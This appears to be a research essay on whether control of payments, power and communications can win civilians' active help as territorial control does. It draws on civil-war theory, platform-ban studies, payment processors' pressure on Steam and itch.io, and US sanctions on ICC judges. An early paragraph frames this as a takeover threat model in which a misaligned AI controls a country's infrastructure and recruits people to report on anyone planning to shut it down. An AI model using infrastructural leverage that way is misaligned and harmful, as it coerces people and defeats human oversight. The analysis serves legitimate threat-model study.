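# Could control of payments, power and communications replace territorial control in winning civilian collaboration?

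## Why civilians help whoever controls their area, and what infrastructure would have to replace

The armed sides in a civil war depend on civilians to inform on their neighbors, feed fighters, carry loads, sit on village committees and join militias. Political scientists call this help collaboration, whatever the helper privately believes. An influential explanation of why civilians help one side and not the other is that they tend to help whichever side controls the place where they live. Control here means exclusive rule over a territory, and it depends on armed men who are present and look likely to stay.

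People also depend on services that someone far away can switch off. A bank can freeze an account, a mobile operator can disconnect a phone, and a grid company can cut power to a district. Infrastructural control is the ability to grant, deny or monitor such a service, and using it often requires no soldiers nearby. It is unclear whether it could win the same active help from civilians as a garrison does.

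Some arguments about AI takeover assume that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would find people to help it. An AI that ran a country's payments, electricity and communications but had no troops there might need people to repair lines, guard buildings and report on anyone planning to shut it down. If civilians help only where armed men stand over them, the AI would have to recruit armed men first. Its lack of an army would be a much smaller obstacle if dependence on the services were enough to make civilians help.

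### Control and collaboration

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas hypothesized that the more control an armed actor has in an area, the more the civilians there will collaborate with it. He set out this idea in *A Theory of Irregular War* (2006), two chapters of his book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*. *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) describes the book as arguably one of the two most influential contributions to its field. Kalyvas counts an area as fully under government control when troops and administrators can move about safely by day and by night. He counts it as under rebel control when rebels can keep government forces out around the clock, so that the state can neither tax nor draft people there. Areas between these two extremes are contested.

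Armed groups may control an area because people there already support them. Kalyvas grants that control and collaboration feed each other, and that prewar sympathies and military resources help decide who holds what at the start. But he argues that control tends to override those sympathies as the war goes on. He cites a British military attaché's report from the Peloponnese in February 1949, during the Greek civil war. According to the report, villagers in guerrilla areas were surly and suspicious for the first few days after government troops arrived, but began to cooperate, especially by providing intelligence, once they realised that the troops meant to stay this time.

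His Vietnamese example is more telling, because attitudes and behaviour moved in opposite directions. The South Vietnamese government and its American allies forced peasants from their villages into camps on government-held land. Many resented this so much that they came to sympathise with the communist Vietcong insurgents. Yet the camps never became a security problem, and most of the refugees tended to collaborate with the authorities.

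Grievances can still matter. Kalyvas notes that peasants in Mozambique and Tanzania hated the new villages their governments had built. In Mozambique, thousands joined the RENAMO rebels, but only after the rebels had driven the army out of their area. Tanzania had no rebel group to join, and no insurgency followed.

Kalyvas writes that "rule presupposes a constant and credible armed presence". An armed group can credibly threaten punishment only where it can keep forces, and when it leaves, its rival moves in. This is also why governments at war tend to hold the cities, even those that favour the rebels, while rebels tend to hold the mountains, even where the villagers dislike them.

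### Compliance and collaboration

Kalyvas uses a story from an American officer's memoir to show how little people's observed behaviour reveals about their beliefs. In the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, a rice farmer might attend a Vietcong rally at midnight and play the exploited peasant while a communist organiser watched. The next morning he might vote in a local election while the government's hamlet chief watched. The Vietcong would then report that 90 percent of the villagers supported the revolution, and the village chief would report that more than 95 percent had voted, nearly all for anti-communists.

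It also shows that some behaviour is of little use to the side that extracts it. The farmer complied with both sides by doing what each demanded and keeping quiet, but he did not collaborate in the sense of giving active help such as information, labour or enforcement. Kalyvas uses a broader definition, in which not betraying a side to its enemy is the minimum of collaboration, so part of his evidence concerns what is called compliance here. The stricter definition matters for infrastructure because a threat to cut off someone's money might well make them obedient and silent without making them an informer.

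However, an armed group does not need many active helpers. Kalyvas cites an average across seven insurgencies between 1940 and 1962, in which the strong supporters of both sides together made up 7 percent of the population. In government-controlled hamlets, the Vietcong were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators. Someone who rules through infrastructure could therefore get the help they need without winning over most of the population.

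### Two kinds of power

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routinely negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. A Chinese emperor had almost unlimited despotic power but had difficulty reaching subjects who were out of his sight. Modern Western democracies have weak despotic power and strong infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot kill opponents or seize their property at will, but the state taxes wages at source, keeps records on everyone and can enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day.

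Infrastructural power lets people influence their rulers as well as the reverse. In what Mann calls a bureaucratic state, which has little despotic power and much infrastructural power, the administration enforces decisions made largely by groups outside the state. Ralph Schroeder, in the *Introduction* to *An Anatomy of Power*, a volume of essays on Mann, describes despotic power as power "over" society and infrastructural power as power "through" it, and adds that the latter reaches upward as well as downward. A ruler who governs through a payment system needs the clerks and engineers who run it and the customers who use it, all of whom can bargain, stall or leave. So can the banks, platforms and utilities that cut people off on a ruler's behalf, so the ruler has to secure their cooperation first.

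The tools can also pass from one group to another. Writing began among officials of the Mesopotamian city-states, and traders and village priests later adopted it and developed it further. "The states could not keep control over their own logistical inventions," Mann writes, and he thinks this is generally true of such inventions. In his view, virtually no technique of power belongs inherently to the state or to anyone else.

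Infrastructural control is narrower than Mann's infrastructural power, since a company can have it without governing anybody. Mann points out that General Motors rules the assembly of cars and some of the economic prospects of its workers, shareholders and customers, but not the territory around Detroit. In his account, only a state combines a centre with authority over a bounded territory.

He argues that armed force has two ranges. Close to the troops, it can govern everyday behaviour. Much further out, it can still secure what he calls "outward compliance": people hand over tribute and refrain from rebellion because they fear a punitive expedition. A remote cut-off of services resembles such an expedition because it comes from outside, does its damage and leaves nobody behind to run the village. If the resemblance holds, control of infrastructure should produce compliance, such as tribute,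 more readily than collaboration, such as informing. But the comparison may understate what a payment network can achieve, because an expedition has to travel to the village, while the network is already in use there and records what people do.

### Selective and general cut-offs

A selective cut-off denies a service to chosen people or organisations because of what they did, while a general cut-off denies it to everyone in a place, regardless of what they did. Research on violence gives a reason to distinguish them. Kalyvas (2004), in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, defined indiscriminate violence as violence that selects victims by group membership, regardless of their individual actions, and argued that it is counterproductive under common conditions. In a later review, *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2012) compared effective coercion to law enforcement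 because both punish individuals for what they have done. If a whole village is punished, an obedient villager gains nothing by obeying and will look to the rival side for protection if that side can provide it.

That last condition carries over to services. People under a general cut-off can turn to a rival provider or to a substitute such as cash or a generator. If they have neither, a blackout may cause great suffering without leading them to support anyone else. General threats can sometimes work, however. Rex Douglass, whose work on Vietnam Kalyvas discusses, argued that a believable threat of random attack could push civilians into giving information, which then made selective attacks possible. Communities that informed more suffered more selective violence and less indiscriminate violence. A threat to cut power to a whole town unless someone names the saboteurs would follow the same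 logic.

Unlike a killing, a cut-off can be reversed, which gives whoever controls the service something to offer. A ruler can promise to restore a person's account in exchange for the name of an opponent, and restoring it costs almost nothing. But people who expect to get their service back, or to find another, have less reason to give in.

### Which of the seven paths need soldiers?

Kalyvas describes seven ways that controlling a place leads civilians to collaborate. He says violence matters more for making the other ways possible than for its direct effect, so removing the soldiers could weaken all seven at once. His reasoning gives only provisional answers about infrastructure.

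Coercion is the most direct way to win collaboration. Whoever holds a village can punish resistance, so opponents flee, fall silent or change sides, and the rest go along. Cutting someone off from payments, power or communications is also a punishment, and losing a bank account can ruin a person, so coercion does not always require soldiers. It probably does when the other side has them. Kalyvas argues that in wartime people come to help the side they fear over the side they prefer, and most people fear being shot more than having their account frozen.

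Control also shields helpers from the other side. In the South Vietnamese province of Long An, far more people joined the communist party and its groups in 1960, after the insurgents had eliminated the government's informers and so removed much of the risk of arrest. According to German reports from occupied Ukraine, potential collaborators were exposed to partisan reprisals unless a garrison was nearby, and an occasional patrol protected nobody. Of the seven paths, this one looks the hardest to follow without armed force. The operator of a phone network could conceal its informers, warn them or pay for their escape, but it could not stop a gunman who already has an informer's name and address. Helpers need much less protection where no armed rival is hunting for them.

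The third path is mechanical ascription, a term Kalyvas takes from a study of the Basque country. Where one side has ruled for a long time, people see joining it as their only option. When the writer Kevin Toolis asked a family in Coalisland, Northern Ireland, why their son had joined the IRA, they struggled to make sense of the question, because they thought describing life in the town answered it. Kalyvas traces this to a monopoly on information, which someone who decides what people can read and whom they can call might build from a distance. But recruits also follow brothers and neighbours who have already joined, so there has to be a local group to join. Control of communications could perhaps replace the local monopoly on information, though only over years, but it would not supply that group.

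People also prefer to side with the expected winner, and they judge who that is by who controls their area. During the war against the French, peasants in Long An saw that the Vietminh, the communist-led independence movement, slept among the people at night while the village councils slept in outposts with the soldiers. Soldiers add to this credibility of rule because their presence is evidence that a ruler will still be there next year. A payment system that everyone uses and no one can replace might provide similar evidence. It would stop doing so once people believed that an opponent could seize the data centre or the substation, so whether it could replace territorial control in this role depends on who can physically reach the equipment.

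Money and electricity can arrive from far away, but in Vietnam the delivery of benefits depended on military control. The Vietcong carried out land reform where they had control, not where landlords exploited their tenants most, and peasants near main roads and military posts kept paying much higher rents. Kalyvas argues that programmes to win "hearts and minds" are bound to fail without control, and that few benefits outweigh a high risk of reprisal. Remote benefits may therefore win a good deal of help in a peaceful city but relatively little where recipients risk being shot.

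Infrastructure could most plausibly replace a garrison in monitoring civilians. Occupiers register inhabitants, compile lists and screen newcomers. A German report of 1942 recommended appointing reliable mayors and local policemen to do this, with German troops nearby. Payment and phone systems now collect some of the same information as a by-product. *State Power and Staying Power*, an article on authoritarian regimes, lists four mechanisms that keep them in power: coercing rivals, extracting revenue, registering citizens and cultivating dependence.

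Some evidence from war suggests that a side can get information from places it does not hold. Kalyvas reports Gonzalo Vargas's finding that paramilitaries in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja attacked selectively in neighbourhoods that guerrillas nearly controlled, relying mainly on guerrilla defectors for intelligence. However, the paramilitaries had gunmen to act on the names. Transaction records show who paid whom, but finding a weapon under the floorboards may still depend on a neighbour talking.

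The last path is through by-products of control that reinforce it. On the Philippine island of Leyte during the Second World War, guerrillas took anyone living in the Japanese-garrisoned town of Tacloban to be pro-Japanese, and some said they would kill any Tacloban man they caught. Most of the townspeople had just happened to live there, but they came to fear the guerrillas. In a divided town in northern Spain that fell to the Nationalists at the start of the civil war, the army drafted all the young men whatever their families' politics, and the next generation was solidly Nationalist. People who keep using a service that the other side condemns could likewise be taken for supporters of whoever provides it. But the effects in these examples came mostly from reprisals and conscription, so this path probably needs an armed party, even if that party is the rival.

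### Why the force behind the switch matters

In most real cases, the party that controls a service also has armed force, or works under the laws of a state that does. This makes it hard to tell whether people give in to the threat of losing the service or to the force behind it. It therefore helps to order the cases by how much force backed each threat. At one end are private companies that can only close an account. At the other is al-Shabaab, a Somali armed group that taxes people in places it does not hold and backs its demands with assassination, so its case challenges the idea that control must be territorial.

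An AI without armed followers would belong near the companies' end of the ordering. If civilians actively help in the cases at that end, soldiers are less necessary than Kalyvas supposed. If they only comply, and informers and enforcers appear only in cases where gunmen are closer, then his condition still holds for people who depend on networks. The ordering is much weaker evidence than an experiment, because the cases also differ in how badly people needed the service and what substitutes they had. In some cases, whoever controlled the service wanted people to stop doing something and never asked for their help.

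## Platform bans and payment companies' rules: exclusion with no force behind it

Social media companies enforce their rules by closing accounts, and have no armed men to send if an owner ignores them. Zhong and Zhang (2025), in *Subdued but Unbroken*, describe the ban, or "deplatforming", as the most extreme form of content moderation. A ban can last a few hours or be permanent. Companies find offenders through automated detection, reports from other users and human reviewers. A ban on a person is a selective cut-off, since it punishes that person for what they posted.

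People who are banned lose their audience immediately and may then lose income. Zhong and Zhang mention Milo Yiannopoulos, a far-right commentator who lost a book deal and a series of campus events and cited his bans as a key factor in his bankruptcy. The conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones's viewership fell sharply after he was removed. If a company removes all of a group's leading members at once, those who return under new names also have trouble finding one another, because they have no surviving account through which to reconnect. Old posts disappear with the account unless the owner has kept copies, as some YouTube creators did by storing their banned videos on a rival site, BitChute.

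### What bans did to audiences and followers

Most research on bans measures whether harmful material reaches fewer people afterwards. Some studies also measure behaviour, such as what people post or which sites they visit. Very few measure loyalty, which bears most closely on whom people would help.

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had been spreading misinformation. Stefan McCabe, David Lazer and colleagues studied the effects in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, using data on more than 500,000 users active between June 2020 and February 2021. Lazer's employer, Northeastern University, reported that the sharing of links to false information fell by about 50 percent. According to *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), followers of the banned accounts reshared less misinformation,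 and some habitual sharers whom Twitter had not banned left voluntarily. The researchers could not reliably tell how much of the fall the bans caused, because so much else happened that week.

These measures cover reach and sharing on one platform. They cannot show that the remaining users were obeying Twitter, because someone who used to reshare a banned account's posts would share less even if they had not changed their mind.

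Facebook's removals of hate organisations provide a cleaner test. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six occasions on which the company removed several hundred core members of such an organisation at once. They followed 26,359 people from the organisations' audiences day by day. Each removal happened once investigators had enough evidence, regardless of what the audience was doing, so audiences whose organisation was still on Facebook could serve as a comparison. Before the removals, people saw an average of 4.9 pieces of hateful content a day. Afterwards they saw nearly half a piece less, and the fall remained when the researchers excluded posts by the removed members.

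The people who had viewed the organisations' posts most reacted differently. They viewed and posted more hateful content and engaged more with one another, but this backlash faded within two months. Thomas and Wahedi, who both worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, conclude that the organisations had been pushing hateful material at people who were not looking for it. If so, most of the audience behaved less hatefully because they were shown less of the material. This does not amount to compliance, since Facebook had demanded nothing of them.

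Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, on 11 January 2021, and it stayed offline until 25 February. This was a general cut-off, because users lost the service whatever they had posted. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used panels of Americans who had agreed to let the Nielsen Company track their devices. It compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites but had hardly used Parler.

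Relative to that comparison group, the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on desktop computers and 17.6 points on phones. The chance that they visited another fringe site, such as Gab or Rumble, rose by 10.9 and 15.9 points. The net effect on their use of fringe sites was small and not statistically significant. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured visits, which are weak evidence of how committed the visitors were, but do show how quickly people found a substitute.

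Exclusion can even make people depend on a rival. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studied Gettr, another alternative to Twitter. Users banned from Twitter were more active on Gettr, and more likely to stay, than similar users who still had Twitter accounts. A company that wanted these people's help would have weakened its position by banning them.

Such substitutes are usually worse than the original. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers and found that the influencers lost attention across the internet, not only on the platform that banned them. Zhong and Zhang cite research in which alternative sites did not make up for the visibility far-right channels lost on YouTube, although some creators who moved to BitChute received a surge of bitcoin donations.

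*Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) examined Voat, a site that absorbed communities banned from Reddit. It found that activity on Voat, talk of migrating there and reactions to Reddit's policies did not always rise and fall together. Its data also could not match individuals across the two sites, so a surge in angry posts about leaving Reddit is weak evidence that anyone left.

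A study by Zhong and Zhang comes closest to measuring loyalty. In August 2018 Twitter removed the accounts of the Proud Boys, a far-right group involved in street violence. Zhong and Zhang analysed over 12 million tweets by about 9,000 supporters from the year before the ban and the year after. They looked at how much the supporters contributed to shared goals, how they interacted and how strongly they identified with the group. The ban did little to reduce cohesion on these measures, though supporters may have looked for wider networks. The study inferred loyalty to the banned group from tweets, and it gives no sign that supporters moved closer to Twitter.

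*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) gives more ambiguous evidence on the January 2021 bans. It tracked 1,778 Twitter accounts belonging to people who had answered a political survey in late 2020. Just after the bans, these people posted more, and the news they shared became more extreme, by roughly the distance between the *Washington Post* and *HuffPost*. Over the following months, the news they shared moved back towards the centre. Matched accounts on Reddit did not follow this pattern. By April 2022, however, 443 of the Twitter accounts were no longer active, and conservatives were more likely to have stopped posting, so the move towards the centre may partly reflect who left. Even a real change in news sharing would not show that users were willing to work for Twitter.

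### How Steam and itch.io came to police their sellers

Payment companies can exclude a business as well as a person. When a customer buys a game by card, the money usually passes through a payment processor such as Stripe, a bank that serves the merchant (the "acquirer") and a card network such as Mastercard or Visa. A shop cut off from these companies may lose most of its sales, even if they objected to only a few of its products.

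In 2025 an Australian campaign group called Collective Shout tried to get games depicting rape and incest removed from Steam, Valve's online store and the largest for PC games. According to *Hundreds of Rape and Incest Games Removed from Steam*, an account by NCOSE, an American anti-pornography organisation that supported the campaign, supporters sent Steam 3,463 emails about a game called *No Mercy*, and 70,000 people signed a petition. Steam did not act, and the game's developer eventually withdrew it in April. The campaigners then asked for the removal of nearly 500 other games, again without success. In May they turned to payment companies, but 1,067 emails to them also had no effect.

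On 11 July Collective Shout published an open letter urging PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies to stop processing payments on platforms that hosted such games. 404 Media reported that Steam changed its guidelines four days later. The new rule banned content that "may violate the rules and standards" of Steam's payment processors, card networks, banks or internet providers. On 23 July itch.io, a popular store for independent games, hid every game marked as adult.

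The payment companies gave different accounts of who had demanded this. In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denied evaluating any game or requiring restrictions on any gaming platform. It said it allowed all lawful purchases but required merchants to have controls against unlawful ones. Valve replied, in a statement quoted in Kotaku's *Mastercard denies pressuring Steam to censor NSFW games* (2025), that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had communicated with processors and their banks instead. Valve told the processors that its policy was to distribute legal games. The processors rejected this and cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, which forbids illegal transactions and any that Mastercard, in its "sole discretion", thinks may damage its goodwill. Violations can bring fines, audits or loss of service.

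According to Stevivor's *itch.io reindexes free NSFW games as Stripe doubles down on moderation*, Stripe, one of itch.io's two payment processors, attributed its refusal to support sexually explicit content to restrictions from its banking partners. It added that card networks generally did support such content.

These statements may all be literally true. A bank could worry about a fine, and a processor could pass that worry on to Valve, without Mastercard reviewing a single game. The campaigners' petition had failed to move Steam, but the payment intermediaries could threaten it effectively because it depended on them. Valve told 404 Media, in *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*, that losing payment methods would stop customers from buying other games on Steam. It therefore withdrew the games, notified their developers and offered them credits towards publishing something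 else.

itch.io had less room to choose. Its statement, *Update on NSFW content* (2025), explained that Valve approves every page before it goes on sale, whereas anyone can publish on itch.io. The store had over 2 million product pages, and it could not rely on sellers' own tags to find the ones that might cause trouble. It was also a small company with limited ability to "push back", and without PayPal it could not have paid many of its creators. So it hid all adult material from its search and browse pages, about 20,000 games by NCOSE's count, and began an audit. A selective demand had turned into something close to a general cut-off for adult games. PC Gamer's *Itch.io is actively reaching out to other payment processors* reported that it also hurt LGBTQ+ and minority creators whose work was less explicit. Intermediaries often overreach in this way, as banks did when they went further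 than United States sanctions on the International Criminal Court required.

After the audit, itch.io planned to make creators of adult games confirm that their content met the policies of the payment processors linked to their accounts. Enforcement of the card network's rules had by then passed to banks and processors, then to the stores, and finally to individual sellers, who would have to judge their own games.

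### Excluded users and dependent firms

None of the studies of bans reports that banned users began to help the platform, for example by informing on others who broke its rules. The platforms had not asked them to, so this is weak evidence that exclusion fails to win collaboration. A permanent ban also leaves a company with little to bargain with, unless it offers to restore the account. Users do report one another's posts, which resembles informing, but they can do this because they dislike a post, without any threat to their own accounts.

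The two stores, by contrast, still had their payment services and could lose them. They actively enforced someone else's standards on third parties by reviewing games, removing pages and writing new rules for their sellers. This meets the definition of collaboration, and no soldier was involved. Parler may be a similar case. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) describes how the network came back online with progressively stricter rules for its users, but it does not establish how much of the change the shutdown caused.

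The payment companies' threat to Steam and itch.io resembled the hypothetical threat to cut power to a whole town unless someone names the saboteurs. The stores had to give up a minority of their sellers or put everyone's sales at risk. But each store's owner can remove any page, so the payment companies needed to influence only one firm per store, which then dealt with thousands of sellers. Nobody in a town has that kind of control over its residents. Infrastructural control may therefore be better at recruiting organisations than individuals.

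The help was also narrow and reluctant. The stores enforced the rules on their own listings, and nothing in their statements suggests that anyone asked them to report on competitors or do work beyond their businesses. While it complied, itch.io was looking for processors more willing to handle adult content. Payment companies have much less power over free games, and by 31 July itch.io had begun to list free adult games again, while paid ones had to wait for further talks with the processors.

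The stores also faced no armed rival who might punish them for cooperating, though the backlash did include serious intimidation. Angry customers flooded the payment companies' call centres with complaints, and NCOSE reports that Collective Shout's staff received death and rape threats. The case supports the view that enforcement in a peaceful country doesn't require soldiers, but it doesn't show that a company would keep enforcing a payment network's rules if doing so put its employees' lives at risk.

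The payment companies also operate under state laws, which can limit whom they exclude. In March 2026 the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, wrote to the chief executives of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard about reports that financial companies had denied customers service because of their political or religious views. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC sends debanking letters to PayPal, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard* (2026) links the letters to an August 2025 executive order, which also covers businesses refused service because they work in a particular lawful industry. The companies' power over Steam thus depended partly on whether the government was willing to let them use it.

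### Self-censorship by people who were never banned

Someone could object that the discussion so far has focused on the people excluded, when a ban may matter mainly for its effect on everyone else. Users who see others lose their accounts may stop discussing a subject, and developers may abandon a game before they submit it to a store.

The objection is a good one, and the Steam case shows how this could happen. Steam's rule covers content that "may" violate standards written by other companies, and Valve did not answer when 404 Media asked where developers could find those standards. A cautious developer would avoid even content that is probably allowed. Even NCOSE's author, who celebrated the removals, agreed that the policy was too vague and could lead to unwarranted removals. itch.io published a list of prohibited themes but acknowledged that people could argue about many of them.

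The effect is difficult to measure because posts that people decide not to write leave no record. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) examines what users do after a moderator removes one of their posts, so it starts with people who have already broken a rule or come close to it. Research by Buntain and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Study sheds light on how deplatforming after the Jan. 6 riot*, came closer to the people who stay silent by studying users who expected to lose their accounts after the Capitol attack. Users who expect to keep their accounts because they have quietly stopped discussing a subject would be harder to find.

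Followers of banned Twitter accounts shared less misinformation after the bans, and this may be partly because they censored themselves. They could equally have had less to reshare, and counts of shared links cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A more informative test would compare new submissions of borderline games before and after Steam's rule, using a store without such a rule as a control. Even then, developers might have stopped making these games because they no longer expected to sell them, rather than because they feared punishment.

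Even widespread self-censorship would be little evidence of active help, because keeping quiet is only compliance. It would still be valuable to a ruler, who would not have to find and punish people who silence themselves. The confirmation step that itch.io planned goes slightly further, because sellers would check their own work and vouch for it, though they would not have to report anyone else's.

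## United States sanctions on the International Criminal Court: cutting judges off from cards and accounts

The card networks that worried Steam are American companies, so the United States government can order them to stop serving particular people, even those who live abroad. Since February 2025 it has used this authority against officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and the crime of aggression. The court sits in The Hague, in the Netherlands, and the United States is not one of its 125 member states.

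The Trump administration wants the court to give up cases against Americans and their allies. In November 2024 the judges issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, his former defence minister, for alleged crimes in Gaza. They had earlier authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that covered alleged crimes by American servicemen.

The United States also has military force, which Mastercard does not. In *Inside the Trump Administration's War on the International Criminal Court*, Gate (2026) accuses Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, of threatening to use it against the court. An American law of 2002 lets the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans whom the court detains. But American troops do not police The Hague, and the sanctions have reached the judges through companies.

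### From a name on a list to a dead bank card

President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which authorises the sanctions, on 6 February 2025. According to JURIST's *US imposes sanctions on two ICC judges who rejected Israeli challenge* (2025), the order covers any foreign person or organisation that takes part directly in an ICC investigation, arrest or prosecution of a "protected person" without the consent of that person's country. Protected persons include Americans, Israelis and personnel of certain other allies.

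The State Department chooses the targets, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds them to its list of sanctioned people and organisations. This freezes any property they have in the United States or that Americans hold for them elsewhere. American people and companies may no longer provide services to them or receive any from them. Someone who wilfully breaks this rule can go to prison for up to 20 years.

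OFAC pursues small violations too. On the day it listed the court itself, it announced a settlement with Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, a freight company, in an unrelated drug-trafficking case. Pegasus had helped import a machine supplied by a listed company and then failed for six months to answer a subpoena fully, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office* (2026). It agreed to pay $175,015, although OFAC judged its conduct "non-egregious".

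A judge in The Hague may have a card from a Dutch or Slovenian bank, but the payments usually run over Visa or Mastercard. Both companies must refuse anyone on the US sanctions list, so the card stops working even if the bank is willing to serve the judge. Apple, Amazon and PayPal must also refuse people on the list. An order from a European shop can fail because the shop ships with UPS, an American firm.

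The order does not directly forbid a European bank to move euros to another European bank for a listed person, but many refuse anyway. A large bank needs dollars and accounts at American banks, and the American government can also sanction foreigners who help a listed person. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States to moving money for sanctioned clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. After that case, a bank has little reason to find out exactly how much it may still do for one judge when it can close the account and lose one customer.

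Lawyers call this over-compliance, which means refusing more than the law requires. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges, calls it "over-enforcement" in JusticeInfo's *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty*. She says banks and online services fear becoming the next targets.

### Chokepoints and surveillance

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why some governments can use networks in this way but most cannot. Networks for payments and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A government with legal authority over a hub, and with agencies able to use that authority, can shut opponents out (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

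Their main financial example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

The judges describe being shut out much more than being watched, but the sanctions also generate information. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on a specialist's blog, notes that anyone holding the court's property must freeze it and report it to OFAC. Most of the apparent violations in the Pegasus case concerned the reporting rules. Occupiers also register people and compile lists, so Farrell and Newman's theory covers more of what a garrison does than the judges' complaints suggest. It is unclear whether American officials have used payment records to learn about the court's investigations.

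### What the judges lost

Beti Hohler of Slovenia was one of the first four ICC judges the United States sanctioned, in June 2025. About ten months later, JusticeInfo reported, she told members of the European Parliament that her card companies had cancelled all her credit cards at once. Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had blocked or closed her accounts overnight and without warning. A European bank she had used for decades told her the next day that it was closing her account, and did so within days. She said that even euro transfers between two European banks could fail.

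The United States added Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, to its sanctions list on 20 August 2025. He booked a hotel in France through Expedia, an American travel company, which cancelled the reservation within hours. Corlin's *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge's daily life into a nightmare* reports that Guillou finds the sanctions hardest to live with where no European company offers the same service. He is 50 and can manage because he remembers life before the internet, but he thinks the same sanctions would be "a true civil death" for a 25-year-old whose whole life was online.

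The United States sanctioned Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, on the same day as Guillou. She told the Associated Press in December 2025 that she had lost her credit cards, e-books she had bought had disappeared from her device, and Amazon's voice assistant had stopped responding to her. She described these as small annoyances that add up.

These losses were serious, but the judges kept their jobs and could still use cash and some European services. Hohler complained as much about uncertainty as about any single loss, because a card or an insurance policy that was valid one day might be gone the next. Some of the judges' relatives also lost American visas or had their work or education disrupted.

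The three asked for protection, and none announced plans to resign or withdraw from a case. Hohler appealed to the European Parliament, and Guillou wants the EU to build its own payment systems, including a digital euro, so that Europeans have alternatives to American ones. By October 2026, three ICC judges were suing the American government to overturn their listings and the order behind them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

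### The listing of the whole court

In July 2026 Rubio announced a campaign to take the International Criminal Court apart "brick by brick, if necessary". JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) notes that the United States has no authority to dissolve the court, because only the member states can. The United States can still try to stop the court from working. On 18 August it sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye of Senegal. On 9 October it sanctioned the court itself.

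By then the United States had sanctioned 17 people and organisations under the order, including nine of the court's 18 judges, four other court officials and three Palestinian human rights organisations. It chose whom to cut off selectively, and sometimes very precisely. The State Department said it sanctioned the two judges listed in December 2025 partly because of how they had voted on an Israeli appeal.

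The October listing is closer to a general cut-off. Rubio objects to a few investigations, but an interpreter working on Ukraine depends on the same payroll and software as a prosecutor working on Gaza. Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) cites a court official's estimate that, at the start of 2025, over 90 percent of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies. The court has since reduced this dependence, but James Patrick Sexton, the institute's sanctions expert, thinks ending it completely is almost impossible.

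OFAC eased the sanctions with four general licences, which allow certain transactions involving the court, its telecommunications and business software, staff pensions and matters concerning some detainees. American companies received six months to end their business with the court (Quell, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, 2026). After the August listings, they had been given only until 17 September (OFAC, *General License No. 12*, 2026). The longer period may simply reflect that an institution is harder to disentangle than a person. It also gives the court's members time to bargain, and the EU responded by welcoming the American "readiness to discuss its concerns" (The Brussels Times, *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system*, 2026).

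The underlying dispute is over jurisdiction. The United States holds that the court has no authority over officials whose government never consented to it, a position set out in the State Department's August 2026 statement *Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat*. Neither the United States nor Israel is a member of the court. According to the German broadcaster DW, Rubio also argues that the court endangers Americans who enforce Trump's immigration policies or strike suspected drug boats.

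The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, allows it to prosecute a non-member's citizen for crimes on a member's territory if national authorities are unwilling or unable to act. *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* (Duval, 2026) applies this rule to Gaza, where the court claims authority over what Israelis do because Palestine joined in 2015. Countries routinely try foreigners for crimes committed on their soil without asking the foreigners' governments. The United States objects that countries cannot hand this power to an international court and then use it against a country that refused to join.

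### The EU's blocking statute

The EU's blocking statute, adopted in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, forbids European people and companies to comply with foreign sanctions named in its annex and lets them claim damages for losses those sanctions cause. Executive Order 14203 is not in the annex, so a European bank that stops serving a judge does not break the statute.

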